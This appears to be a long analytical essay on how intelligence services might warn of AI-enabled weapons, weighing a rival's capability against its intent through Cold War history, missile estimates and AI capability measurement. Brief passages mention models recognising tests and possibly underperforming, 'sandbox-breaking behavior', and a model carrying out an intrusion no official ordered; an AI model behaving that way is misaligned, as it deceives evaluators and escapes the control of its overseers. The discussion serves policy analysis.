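# Warning of AI-Enabled Weapons from a Rival's Capability Rather Than Its Intent

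## What it means to warn of an AI-enabled weapon

Intelligence services exist in large part to warn, which means noticing dangers to the state and telling its leaders in time to act. They have long distinguished what a rival can do (its capability) from what its leaders have decided or want to do (their intent). A state can have one without the other, as when it has a large arsenal but no wish to fight. Analysts have argued for decades about whether capability or intent should trigger a warning when they have good evidence on only one.

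General-purpose artificial intelligence makes that argument harder. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) describes the leading systems as able, though unevenly, to write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help plan multi-step technical work. A country that builds such systems for its drug companies also acquires some of the means to look for new weapons, even if no one there has thought of doing so. A rival's intelligence service has to decide whether that alone deserves a warning.

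### Strategic and tactical warning

Practitioners disagree on what a warning is. Proctor (2024), in *The Warning Renaissance*, reviewed the American literature, consulted experts, and found definitions that often contradict one another. Some elements recur across these definitions. A warning counters surprise, leaves leaders time to decide, and is an explicit message rather than a hint in a longer paper. Warning analysts also consider what is possible, whereas most analysts ask what is most likely. They can therefore properly warn of an improbable weapon, but the warning does not make the weapon more probable.

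The most common division is between tactical and strategic warning. Davis (2003), writing for the CIA's Sherman Kent Center, defines tactical warning as the search for a specific incident, including who will strike, where, when and how. He counts a rival's "menacing weapons breakthrough" among such incidents. Strategic warning comes well before any sign of a particular incident and rests mostly on inference. Leaders learn from it that the character or level of a threat has changed, so that they can rethink their plans and defences.

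Davis compares strategic warning to the situation of a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come. Outdoor lights deter some burglars, good locks stop others, and an alarm shortens the visits of those who get in. The homeowner pays for all of these without knowing whether a burglar will ever come, and cannot spend the same money on flood insurance. A sound warning also does not guarantee a response. On Davis's reading of the public record, American officials received and believed strategic warning of a major al-Qaeda attack before 11 September 2001 but did not take measures to match it.

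Proctor would drop both terms, because he thinks they cause misunderstanding, and sort the work by function instead. In his scheme, analysts doing exploratory warning survey the full range of threats to inform strategy and spending, while those doing transition warning closely follow one identified threat. Concern about a rival's AI research in general would fall under exploratory warning, and watching one suspicious laboratory would fall under transition warning. The older term "strategic warning" is still useful for a weapon that nobody has built yet, because it means notice of a possible danger early enough to change plans, forces or policy.

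A standing warning is a special case that stays in force for as long as a capability exists, even without evidence that anyone has decided to use it. This fits a little awkwardly with Davis's definition, under which strategic warning reports a change. A standing warning reports a change only on the day an analyst issues it. After that it describes a condition, and leaders may stop reading it.

### Capability, intent and indicators

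The CIA took its idea of capability from the armed forces. Its *Notes in National Intelligence* defines a capability as "a course of action or a faculty for development" within someone's capacity. The phrase "a faculty for development" matters for AI because it covers things that do not exist yet. A state's capability is what it could do with the means it has or could soon have, regardless of what it intends to do.

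Intent is harder to judge than capability, since it depends on a few people who may be hiding it or may not have made up their minds. Misjudging it can have very serious consequences. Yarhi-Milo, who studies how states read one another's intentions, suggests that the twentieth century might have gone differently had British leaders grasped the scope of Nazi Germany's aims in the 1930s. She also gives an example of two states guessing at each other's intentions, quoting an American ambassador on the "question mark" over China's and Chinese officials who took American policy for a ploy to hold back their country's growth.

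Analysts make such guesses from indicators, which are observable signs that a feared development is more or less likely. Kritz (2024) credits the concept largely to Cynthia Grabo, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, and gives the example of terrorists buying bomb materials. Analysts need a baseline to interpret an indicator. Under the US Defense Warning Network's handbook, which Proctor draws on, they first write a "statement of normalcy", because twenty new virologists at an institute mean little unless analysts know how many it usually hires in a year. A baseline is hard to set for AI because normal research practice keeps changing.

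### Singer's formula

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer put capability and intent into a single line:

Perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* traces the defence world's standard threat equation to this paper, which Singer wrote as part of an argument about disarmament. He wanted states to hand their weapons over to the United Nations, which would have lowered the capability term. The CIA had already set out to estimate "Soviet capabilities and intentions" in 1950, and Singer's contribution was to multiply the two.

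Because capability and intent are multiplied rather than added, the threat is zero if either is zero, however large the other is. Greenhough points out that the Cold War threat ended because the intent disappeared when the Soviet Union fell, even though nobody had first removed the capability.

If perceived threat is the product of capability and intent, a hostile state with almost no capability is a small perceived threat today. But each added unit of capability raises that threat by the size of the intent term, so a technology that spreads capability adds most to the perceived threat from states that already mean harm, and almost nothing to that from states with no hostile purpose.

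The perceived threat is hard to estimate when either term is unknown. Suppose, for illustration, that capability and intent both run from 0 to 1 and that an analyst puts a rival's capability at 0.8. If intent could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.9, the perceived threat, which is the product of the two, could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.72, an eighteenfold range. Measuring capability better does not narrow that ratio, because all of it comes from uncertainty about intent. An analyst can remove the range by fixing intent at a constant, as a standing warning in effect does, so that the perceived threat varies only with capability. Setting the constant at 1 assumes that every rival has the maximum hostile intent.

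Both of Singer's terms are also estimates, which can be too low or too high. Davis recalls that in September 1962 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union would not put nuclear weapons in Cuba, which amounted to a low estimate of intent. Forty years later, American intelligence judged that Iraq had continued its programmes for weapons of mass destruction, but US forces found no evidence of them after the invasion.

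The Federation of American Scientists applies the same equation to AI and calls it a heuristic, which seems right. The federation cautions that the terms of a longer risk formula, which includes this equation, are not always independent, and the same caution applies here. For example, an analyst would count one fact twice by raising the capability estimate after seeing a rival's new laboratory, then raising the intent estimate on the reasoning that the rival would not have built it otherwise.

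### What would count as an AI-enabled weapon

An AI-enabled weapon is one whose discovery, design or production depended on AI doing much of the research. A nerve agent would qualify if an AI model had found the molecule, even though the weapon itself contains no AI. A drone that uses AI to pick its own targets would not qualify if human engineers had done all the work of developing it.

A cyber tool is the simplest example. A model that finds an unknown flaw in software can then write code to exploit it, and once that code is written, the weapon more or less exists as a file. The Federation of American Scientists notes that defenders want the same skill because they have to find a flaw before they can repair it.

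A novel biological or chemical agent takes more steps to get from research to weapon. People might use a model to design a toxic compound or a change to a pathogen, but they still have to make it, test it, produce enough of it and find a way to deliver it. The computing involved may look just like drug discovery, because much of the work is the same.

Suppose AI learned to detect a submarine's very faint traces in ocean data. The method would hurt nobody by itself, but states that keep nuclear missiles at sea rely on their submarines staying hidden so that they can retaliate after an attack has destroyed everything on land. A rival with this method could threaten their ability to retaliate without building any new missiles, and oceanographers with no military purpose might be the ones who discover it.

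Singer's formula does not fit the submarine case well. If the oceanographers publish their method and their government has no hostile intent, the formula puts the threat close to zero, yet every navy that depends on hiding its submarines has a serious problem. The concept of strategic technological surprise fits better. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) defines it as a development that unexpectedly invalidates core planning assumptions, alters a strategic domain and so requires a major response, and argues that it can happen with no human intention behind it. This is a reason to warn on capability, but it only justifies telling leaders that their plans rest on a faulty assumption, not that a particular rival is hostile. Langan Riekhof and Lin also concede that whether a surprise counts as strategic is partly up to the policymakers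 who react to it.

### Two proposed triggers

Analysts could detect older kinds of weapons programme by looking for a test site, a special material such as enriched uranium, or a large specialised workforce. An AI-enabled programme may show none of these, at least in its early stages, because much of the work can run on ordinary commercial computers, simulation can replace some tests, and AI models can do the work of some specialists. The AI itself remains visible, so it is tempting to base the warning on it.

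One candidate trigger for a warning is a rival's general AI research capability, meaning its ability to have AI do scientific and engineering research using its laboratories, models and computing power. Much of the evidence is public. Langan Riekhof and Lin describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 model shocked American policymakers in 2025 but not most AI researchers, who had been following the papers, patents and commercial activity that pointed to China's progress. But this trigger is so broad that it would apply to every technically advanced country, including allies. A general research capability also has no natural starting date and doesn't point to any particular weapon.

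The other candidate is a model's crossing of a dangerous-capability threshold, the level of ability in a field such as cyber attack or biology at which a developer or government says a model needs extra safeguards. A crossing is far easier to write a warning about because it has a date and a subject. But a developer sets a threshold to decide how to protect its own model from misuse. A crossing shows that the model could help someone who misused it, but not whether the developer's government plans to misuse it.

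An analyst who relied on companies to announce when their models cross a capability threshold would also hear most about the most candid countries, because a company that publishes no test results will not trigger a warning.

In Singer's terms, both triggers inform only the capability estimate. Both also come some way before a weapon, at the stage specialists call latency, which means having most of what a weapon requires but not the weapon itself.

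### Whose intent

Some writers on AI risk argue for capability-based assessment for a different reason. They say that an AI system's own aims are unclear and that a model may behave differently in testing than in use, so an assessor should ignore intent and look only at what the system can do. Such arguments come from a wider view, described by the Federation of American Scientists, that sufficiently advanced systems could themselves become threat actors with goals nobody gave them. The Federation contrasts this with the view that the threat still comes from people, whom AI makes more capable.

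That argument about machines, whether or not it is right, does not apply to governments. A government leaves evidence that a model does not, in its budgets, orders, appointments, and the treaties it has kept or broken. Uncertainty about what goes on inside State B's model is no reason to stop asking what State B's leaders want. The worry about a system acting on its own applies equally to the models of the country giving the warning.

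The two senses of intent overlap in one case. If a model carried out an intrusion that no official had ordered, the victim could easily mistake it for policy. The federation makes the general point that AI can complicate intent when people delegate decisions to systems whose behaviour outsiders then misinterpret. This is a fairly strong reason for care in attributing an attack.

### State A and State B

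In a hypothetical case, State A watches State B, a rival with which it is at peace. State B's companies have a model that has crossed a published threshold for cyber capability and also speeds up biology research. State A knows of no decision in State B to build a weapon.

State A's estimate of State B's capability for cyber attack is fairly high, although companies own the model, so it adds to State B's capability only to the extent that the government could get access to it. The estimate for biology is vaguer, because faster research could speed up work on vaccines or on weapons, and the known facts fit both. State A has almost no information for the intent term. It has seen no sign of a decision, but State B could have made one without State A seeing any sign of it.

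Both triggers have arguably been met, so an analyst in State A could issue a standing warning today. The analyst could instead wait for some indicator of a decision, but it might come too late or not at all. If State A has a comparable AI industry, an analyst in State B following the same rules could be drafting the same warning about State A.

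## How intelligence services weigh capabilities against intentions

For about a century, army staffs have had to choose, as State A does, between acting on a rival's capability and waiting for signs of its intent. They settled on a rule, which civilian intelligence agencies later borrowed, debated and partly dropped.

### The Army rule

Under mid-twentieth-century US Army doctrine, an intelligence officer first listed what the enemy was able to do. The officer then added how likely each action was, but only where evidence supported a judgement. The commander tested each of his possible plans against every item on the list before choosing one.

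The rule of judging an enemy's capabilities rather than his intentions dates from after the First World War, according to Kehm's *Notes on Some Aspects of Intelligence Estimates*. Until then, officers had estimated the enemy's mission first and used it to predict what he would do next. Critics thought this required clairvoyance and tempted commanders to rely entirely on one guess. An instructor at the Army's staff college supported this criticism with the example of General von Kluck, a German commander who changed his mind four times in one day of the war and issued three different orders. A spy who accurately reported von Kluck's intentions that morning could have misled his own side by the afternoon.

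Kehm complains that officers too often listed capabilities but left out the likelihoods, which the rule also required. He says they treated estimating intentions as fortune-telling.

The CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* devoted its January 1956 issue to the resulting dispute. Colonel Sanford Kirtland had attacked the rule two years earlier in an Air War College thesis. He argued that only a side with far more force than its enemy can safely decide on capabilities alone, and that commanders who do so always choose the cautious plan. He also thought the rule left out capabilities the enemy might acquire between the estimate and the action. Kehm answered that a weaker side still has to see its bad options to pick the least bad one. He conceded that the rule makes leaders cautious, but thought they usually should be. He added that the rule had always covered what the enemy would have at the time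 of the action, which the officer had to forecast.

Kirtland's first objection applies more strongly to AI-enabled weapons than it did to armies. A staff could list what a German corps might do next, but nobody can list every weapon that a general research capability might produce, so no state can prepare for them all.

Abbot Smith, a historian writing in the same issue, thought that even a national estimate in the 1950s could not list every capability a country had. Britain could have conquered Iceland, which would have affected American security, but no estimate mentioned it. Smith would leave out a capability if using it served none of the country's aims, ran against its leaders' political or moral compulsions, or would do the country more harm than good. All three tests concern intent, so an analyst who applies them is already estimating intent when listing capabilities. Smith knew that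 such judgements can be wrong, since few people had expected Yugoslavia's Tito to turn against Stalin, and he advised rejecting many capabilities as improbable "but none as impossible".

He also distinguished gross capability, what a state could do unopposed, from net capability, what it could do against the opposition it would meet. If the United States and the Soviet Union both grew stronger in the same proportion, each gained gross capability but no net capability. Kehm disliked these terms because he thought a capability means something only in stated circumstances, but the distinction is useful for cyber weapons. Suppose State B's new model finds twice as many flaws in State A's software as the old one did. State B's gross capability, which is all a published test score measures, has doubled, but its net capability may not have changed if State A uses a similar model to find and repair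 the same flaws first.

In the end Kehm agreed that estimates should cover both capabilities and intentions. He proposed a separate paragraph on intentions, in which the officer either gives the evidence or admits there is none. The journal's review of Kirtland's thesis gives a good reason for this. An analyst who believes he is reporting facts about capability may be passing on guesses about intent, with more confidence than they deserve.

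### When a build-up is evidence of intent

Cynthia Grabo, who spent about thirty years on warning, first wrote her textbook *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002) for American analysts in the early 1970s. In it she accepts the Army rule for a commander in the field. Her example is Korea in November 1950, when American and allied troops kept advancing towards the Chinese border although they had already taken Chinese prisoners and identified Chinese units. Their leaders presumed that China did not intend to intervene in strength, so they had prepared no defence when the main Chinese attack came late that month.

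She thinks the rule is not enough at the national level. Leaders expect intelligence services to tell them what will happen, and after a surprise they are not consoled that an analyst had noted the capability. She also argues that capability can be hard to judge. The Chinese force that assembled in Manchuria in 1950 was probably at least double most estimates. Later in the decade, American analysts considerably overestimated Soviet missile strength, which produced the so-called missile gap. In Vietnam and Laos, intent was sometimes clearer than capability. Captured documents and prisoners could reveal the plans for a whole season, while analysts struggled to work out whether enough supplies would get through to carry them out.

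Grabo advises analysts to infer intent from capability. An extraordinary build-up, she writes, is "often the single most important and valid indication of intent", because states do not usually pay for one unless they expect to use it. Her example is the Allied build-up in England in the spring of 1944, which gave the German high command little reason to doubt that an invasion was intended. The inference is stronger when the build-up is sudden, abnormal and large compared with the other side's forces, and when no convincing evidence points the other way. Even then she claims only that an attack is probable, since a state may get what it wants by negotiation and call the attack off.

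She also noticed that analysts who accept this reasoning during a war resist it in peacetime, when they offer strained explanations for the same troop movements. Those who say that intelligence cannot judge intent have usually been judging it already. An analyst who reports nothing new about a quiet border for months is estimating every day that the neighbour does not mean to attack.

Grabo's inference applies poorly to AI. A rival's AI build-up can be large, sudden and expensive, but it has an obvious innocent explanation. Unlike the landing craft massed opposite Normandy, data centres, chips and research staff have civilian customers, so a country would invest in them even if it planned no weapon. The inference gets stronger as the equipment becomes more specialised. A sudden order for machinery to produce a toxic agent by the tonne would come much closer to what Grabo had in mind, but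 the AI part of the work may be over by then.

### The most likely and the most dangerous course

Current US military doctrine compromises between planning for an enemy's capabilities and planning for its intentions. Intelligence staffs describe several courses of action open to the enemy, including at least the most likely and the most dangerous. The commander plans mainly for the most likely one and keeps some resources in reserve for the most dangerous.

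Kehm recalls an officer, later a general, who taught his staff to choose whatever plan did best against the enemy's "most dangerous capability". Kehm thought this was really a guess about intent, because it assumes that the enemy will choose the worst thing he can do. Listing the enemy's most likely course alongside his most dangerous one makes that assumption visible.

From State A's perspective, State B's most likely course is that its companies go on selling software and designing drugs. The most dangerous course is that State B's government secretly takes over the companies' models to develop a pathogen. Both descriptions are useful, but neither includes a probability, so a leader who reads them side by side could easily treat them as equally likely.

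### Three misjudgements

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel together. Israeli military intelligence had watched their forces mass for weeks and counted them fairly well. But its senior officers believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had the aircraft or missiles to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. They explained the Egyptian movements as an exercise.

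Israel's mistaken belief about Egypt's intent itself rested on an argument from capability, so this was not simply a case of ignoring capability in favour of intent. The Israelis reasoned that Egypt could not win the war they imagined and so would not start one. President Sadat had chosen a smaller war, to seize a strip of land across the Suez Canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles, and he had enough forces for that. The Army rule would have had Israel mobilise much earlier, but mobilising on capability could also mean paying for false alarms. Israel had raised its readiness at considerable expense that spring, and no attack came.

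American analysts made a similar error before Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. Davis (2002), in *Improving CIA Analytic Performance*, recounts that for a year they repeatedly judged an Iraqi attack unlikely in the near term. They based this judgement on the assumption that Iraq needed several years to recover from its war with Iran, which hardly anyone examined because nearly everyone shared it. Reformers at the CIA later asked analysts to state which assumptions a forecast depends on and what events would show that one of them no longer held.

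The October 2002 US estimate on Iraq made the opposite mistake. Its main judgement was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Analysts had little recent direct evidence of this, so they inferred it from Iraq's past behaviour and assumed aims. Iraq had owned and used chemical weapons, had deceived inspectors in the 1990s and had never fully accounted for its old stocks, and analysts assumed that Saddam Hussein still wanted such weapons. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser before the war, later defended the belief by saying that Saddam had used such weapons before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Separating Fact from Bush Administration Fiction About Iraq's Suspected WMD (Again)*. The association points out that parts of the intelligence community had disagreed with key findings at the time.

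Hans Blix, who led the United Nations inspectors, said in an interview for Arms Control Today's *Bush Administration Defends Intelligence Findings on Iraq* that he had warned officials not to equate unaccounted-for weapons with existing ones. The American team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had destroyed its chemical stockpile in 1991. An analyst who strictly followed the Army rule would have had to state what Iraq demonstrably possessed before discussing what it wanted, and would have had much less to report. For State B too, a record of past weapons work is evidence about its aims, not about what it now has.

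### The Rumsfeld Commission

In 1995, US intelligence agencies judged that no country beyond the major declared nuclear powers would develop a missile able to threaten the 48 contiguous states or Canada in the next 15 years. Several leading members of Congress attacked the estimate. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* lists complaints that it had played down foreign help to missile programmes and had been unrealistic about the chance of a country selling a long-range missile outright.

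Congress ordered two outside reviews. The first, chaired by former CIA director Robert Gates, criticised parts of the estimate. But according to the Arms Control Association, his panel rejected the charge that politics had shaped it and agreed that hostile developing states were unlikely to have such missiles before 2010. The second was the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, known as the Rumsfeld Commission after its chairman, the former and future defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld. Its nine members worked for six months with access to classified data and issued a unanimous report in July 1998.

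Earlier analysts had estimated what a country was likely to do next by looking at what it had visibly achieved and comparing that with the old American and Soviet programmes. The commissioners instead asked what a country could do, given everything that American intelligence might be missing. They gave three reasons for the change. New missile powers did not need accuracy, safety or large numbers, so they could move faster than the superpowers had. They could also get extensive help from abroad, and they were increasingly able to hide important parts of their work.

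Their method, which Davis describes as a variant of alternative analysis, was to imagine several ways of acquiring a missile, work out what signs each would leave, and compare those signs with the known facts. As long as analysts could not rule out an alarming possibility, they had to tell leaders what would follow if it were real.

The Commission judged that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The United States might not know about the decision for several of those years. The Commission counted Iran's five years from its decision, "whether that decision has already been made or is yet to be made". In some scenarios, such as a purchase of finished missiles or a launch from a ship, there might be little or no warning before deployment. It therefore recommended that the government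 review every policy that relied on long warning.

About six weeks later, on 31 August 1998, North Korea tried to put a satellite into orbit with a Taepo Dong-1 rocket. The attempt failed, but the rocket had a third stage that American intelligence had not known about. This supported at least what the commissioners had said about gaps in the evidence.

### The 1999 estimate and its critics

The Intelligence Community's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999) adopted much of the new approach. It covered both what countries "could" do and what they were likely to do by 2015. The agencies expected the United States to face intercontinental missile threats from Russia, China and North Korea, probably from Iran and possibly from Iraq. Some analysts objected in the text that the prominence of "could" gave too much credence to developments that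 might prove implausible.

The agencies also treated a space rocket in hostile hands as a potential missile, because the two share most of their parts. A country could test the booster, and in most cases the guidance, under cover of a satellite launch. A warhead's return through the atmosphere was the one step it could not disguise this way. This is a useful precedent for AI because analysts handled a dual-use technology by looking for the step with no civilian counterpart.

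Cirincione (2000), in *Assessing the Assessment*, argued that the agencies reported a greater missile threat than in earlier estimates almost entirely because they had loosened their criteria, while the missile programmes themselves had advanced only gradually. He identified three changes. The agencies now considered what a country could do as well as what it was likely to do. They širened the target from the 48 contiguous states to any part of all 50. This brought in the tip of Alaska's island chain and shortened the range a missile needed by some 5,000 kilometres. They also dated a threat from a missile's first flight test instead of its deployment, which comes about five years later.

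He also showed that nobody applied the "could" standard evenly. According to the 1995 estimate, India, Israel and Japan could build intercontinental missiles in as little as five years. The agencies did not treat these countries as threats because they thought them unlikely to make the investment, which was a judgement about intent. Thielmann, a former State Department intelligence official, was harsher in *Rumsfeld Reprise*. He accused Rumsfeld of preferring highly unlikely worst cases to the considered views of professionals, and saw the same habit in the handling of Iraq.

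### How the forecasts did

| Country | Commission (1998) | Intelligence Community (1999) | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | About five years from a decision | Taepo Dong-2 test probably in 1999, unless politics delayed it | First Taepo Dong-2 test failed in 2006; first intercontinental missile tests in July 2017 |
| Iran | About five years from a decision | Analysts ranged from "likely before 2010" to less than an even chance by 2015 | Small satellite in orbit in 2009; no confirmed intercontinental missile test by mid-2025 |
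| Iraq | Ten years, once UN controls ended | Analysts ranged from "likely before 2015" to "unlikely before 2015" | No such missile before or after the 2003 invasion |

The older estimates were more accurate as forecasts. The 1995 judgement held for its full 15 years, and the most sceptical group of analysts in 1999 turned out to be right about Iran. But anyone who had planned on the 1995 estimate much beyond 2010 would have been surprised, because North Korea tested missiles of intercontinental range in 2017.

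The Rumsfeld Commission's forecast is harder to score, because its five years started from a decision that outsiders might not see. North Korea needed 19 years from the date of the report. A defender can reply that North Korea's leaders decided late, or that the pause in long-range testing they agreed to in September 1999 slowed the work. The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission’s Predictions* claimed in its title that later intelligence had confirmed the commission's predictions. But almost no outcome could disprove the five-year figure, because one can always date the decision to five years before a missile appears, or say that there was no decision if none does. The figure may well have been sound as an engineering estimate. A president could not use it to predict when a missile would appear, although the people then arguing for a national missile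 defence had every reason to read it that way.

The same construction is still in use. In 2025 the US Defense Intelligence Agency assessed that Iran could have intercontinental missiles by 2035 if it decided to. This improves on the 1998 wording in one respect, by giving a calendar date that people can check. But only the "if" clause addresses intent, and it is the first part people drop when they repeat the sentence. The agency's ten-year horizon is also a little awkward, because in 1998 the commissioners had given Iran five years from a decision.

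### Which rule fails for which weapon

Long-range missiles are perhaps the strongest case for waiting before issuing a warning. A country has to flight-test them, other countries can see the tests, and several years usually pass between the first serious sign and a usable force. For such weapons, a warning based on what a country could build tends to come too early, and little is lost by estimating what it is likely to build and revising that estimate every year.

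A cyberattack may give no sign of intent before it happens. Once a model has written a working attack, a government can decide to use it in an afternoon, without the kind of build-up that Grabo looked for. An analyst who waits for evidence of intent will probably find it only in the attack itself. Capability is therefore the better basis for a warning, provided the estimate excludes flaws that defenders have already fixed. Such a warning can justify patching software, but not accusing a particular state.

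Biological and chemical weapons are harder to judge because both kinds of rule fail. Almost any country with a drug industry could make some such weapon within a few years of deciding to, so analysts can't use the "could" standard to tell State B from a country like Switzerland. But if they start from intent, they risk repeating the mistake made over Iraq, when an old record and an assumed motive were taken as evidence of weapons that weren't there. Kehm's separate paragraph is probably the best protection available. In it, the analyst must list any evidence that someone has decided to build a weapon, leaving out anything about laboratories or models, and write "none" if there isn't any.

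The Army rule suits the submarine-detection method because the danger does not depend on anyone's intent. The analyst reports what the method can find when submarines patrol as they actually do, and the navy starts changing how it hides them.

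## Measuring a rival's AI capability

To base a warning on capability, State A has to estimate what State B's AI can do. It can collect much of the evidence without spies, because companies advertise their models and sell access to them. But those companies choose what to test and release, so the evidence is good on some points and missing on others.

### Public benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that anyone can use to compare models. Developers publish scores with nearly every release, so an analyst can follow a country's progress from month to month. Scores can rise abruptly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports results from a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model tries to break into practice systems. GPT-5, from the American developer OpenAI, scored 27% in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November.

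A score depends partly on how the tester runs the model. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested OpenAI's flagship GPT-6 Astra on a biology benchmark with web search on, while the models in the comparison had worked without it. Correcting this lowered Astra's score from 61.6% to 59.2%. Comparisons between countries are more prone to such errors because developers in different countries have no reason to agree on settings.

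Refusals distort the scores more. GPT-Rosalind-6, which OpenAI released to approved biology organisations on 30 October 2026, has the same weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model behaves) as GPT-6 Astra. The two products differ only in what they will answer and who may use them. Yet on a test of knowledge relevant to biological risk, Rosalind got 78.3% right and Astra 63.3%, largely because Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and Rosalind 9.4%. OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as correct, to allow for ability that safety training may hide, and Rosalind's was 85.0%. A government that held the weights could probably train the refusals away, so the safest assumption for State B's models is the highest of these figures.

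Models also increasingly recognise tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the latest model from Anthropic, another American developer, voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Anthropic model that it was being tested. If a model does worse whenever it suspects a test, its score understates what it can do. A foreign analyst who has only the published score can't look inside the model or compare its behaviour in training, as its developer can.

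### Government tests of foreign models

Two government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Department of Commerce and the UK's AI Security Institute, run their own tests. They can test a foreign model if its developer sells access to it. They learn more if the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, because they can then run it privately, remove its refusals and give it as much computing time as they like.

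In spring 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier, a longer lag than DeepSeek's own scores had suggested. Testers measure the lag by finding the earlier American model that performs about as well and counting the months between the two releases. The UK institute also estimated in 2026 how far Chinese open-weight models trail on cyber tasks alone. An estimate for a single field is more useful for a warning, because a country can be well behind in general ability but closer in that field.

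An analyst can use the lag between two countries to estimate when one will reach a capability the other already has. OpenAI declared in September 2026 that a model had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. If the eight-month lag also held for cyber, a Chinese open-weight model would be about as capable by May 2027, whether or not its developer announced anything. But the estimate covers only what Chinese companies have published. If a company or ministry had a better model it kept private, the true lag would be shorter.

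The UK institute measures cyber ability more realistically than most benchmarks. It built a simulated company network, called a cyber range, in which a full attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. With a fixed amount of computing, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Using ten times as much computing improved results by up to 59%. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, also from Anthropic, had finished all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

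This is strong evidence that a model can carry an attack through many dependent stages. It is weaker evidence that a model could do so on a defended network, because the range had no staff watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The effect of the budget also matters for State A, because a government can spend far more on one operation than a tester spends on one run. These results are therefore closer to a minimum for a rich state than to an average.

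### Computing power

Chips are harder to hide than software. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. State A can estimate State B's share of this computing power from sales records, electricity use and satellite images of construction sites, but it will probably miss smuggled chips and those inside military facilities.

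State B's chip count is a better measure of the models it could train than of the models it could run. Barnett estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the finished model. The weights of the best open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A small weapons laboratory running a downloaded model would hardly change the national chip count.

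Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. The estimates Barnett cites range from a threefold to a sixtyfold reduction each year. If a model takes 30,000 chips to train today, training an equally able one in the same time a year later would take 10,000 chips at the slow rate and 500 at the fast one. Because the range is so wide, an analyst can use a chip count to conclude that State B is a serious competitor, but not that a particular ability will stay out of its reach for long.

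### What the developers' thresholds mean

Developers' own safety reports contain the most detail and are the source of dangerous-capability thresholds. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each of three fields. A High model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A Critical model brings a meaningful risk of a kind of threat with no ready precedent. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also while it develops a Critical one.

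Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 briefly defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. The summary by hugobowne in *CB Threat Models* adds that help under CB-1 must extend to deploying the weapon, which must have serious potential for catastrophic damage.

| Threshold | A model reaches it if it can | Position in early December 2026 |
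|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: High | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered | Declared for several models, including GPT-Rosalind-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry: Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human help | Not declared |
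| OpenAI, cyber: High | Automate whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Declared for several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol |
| OpenAI, cyber: Critical | Without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal | Declared for GPT-6 Astra on 1 September, then for at least four more models |
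| Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help someone with a basic technical background to make or obtain a known weapon and deploy it | Judged reached by Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Functionally replace the rare expert talent that limits the development of novel weapons | Judged not reached, by Mythos 5.1 in September or Mythos 5.2 in November |

Each company rates its own models. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the process. The test scores alone do not decide the outcome. GPT-Rosalind-6, for instance, passed OpenAI's preset thresholds for High in three of four biology tests, but according to Infobae, OpenAI cautions that these tests do not fully examine a model's ability to cause biological harm.

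Anthropic's procedure is similar in this respect, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, has been able to request outside review of its risk reports since April 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November release, thezvi agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but complained that nobody outside Anthropic knows what score would have changed that conclusion. State A's analysts cannot apply CB-2 to a Chinese model if Anthropic has not said what result would count as reaching it.

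Outside testers provide some check. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests on several versions of the model, including an unreleased one with no biological safeguards. SecureBio found mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct jump in biological ability. But SecureBio depended on OpenAI for the version without safeguards, and State A cannot expect the same help from State B's companies.

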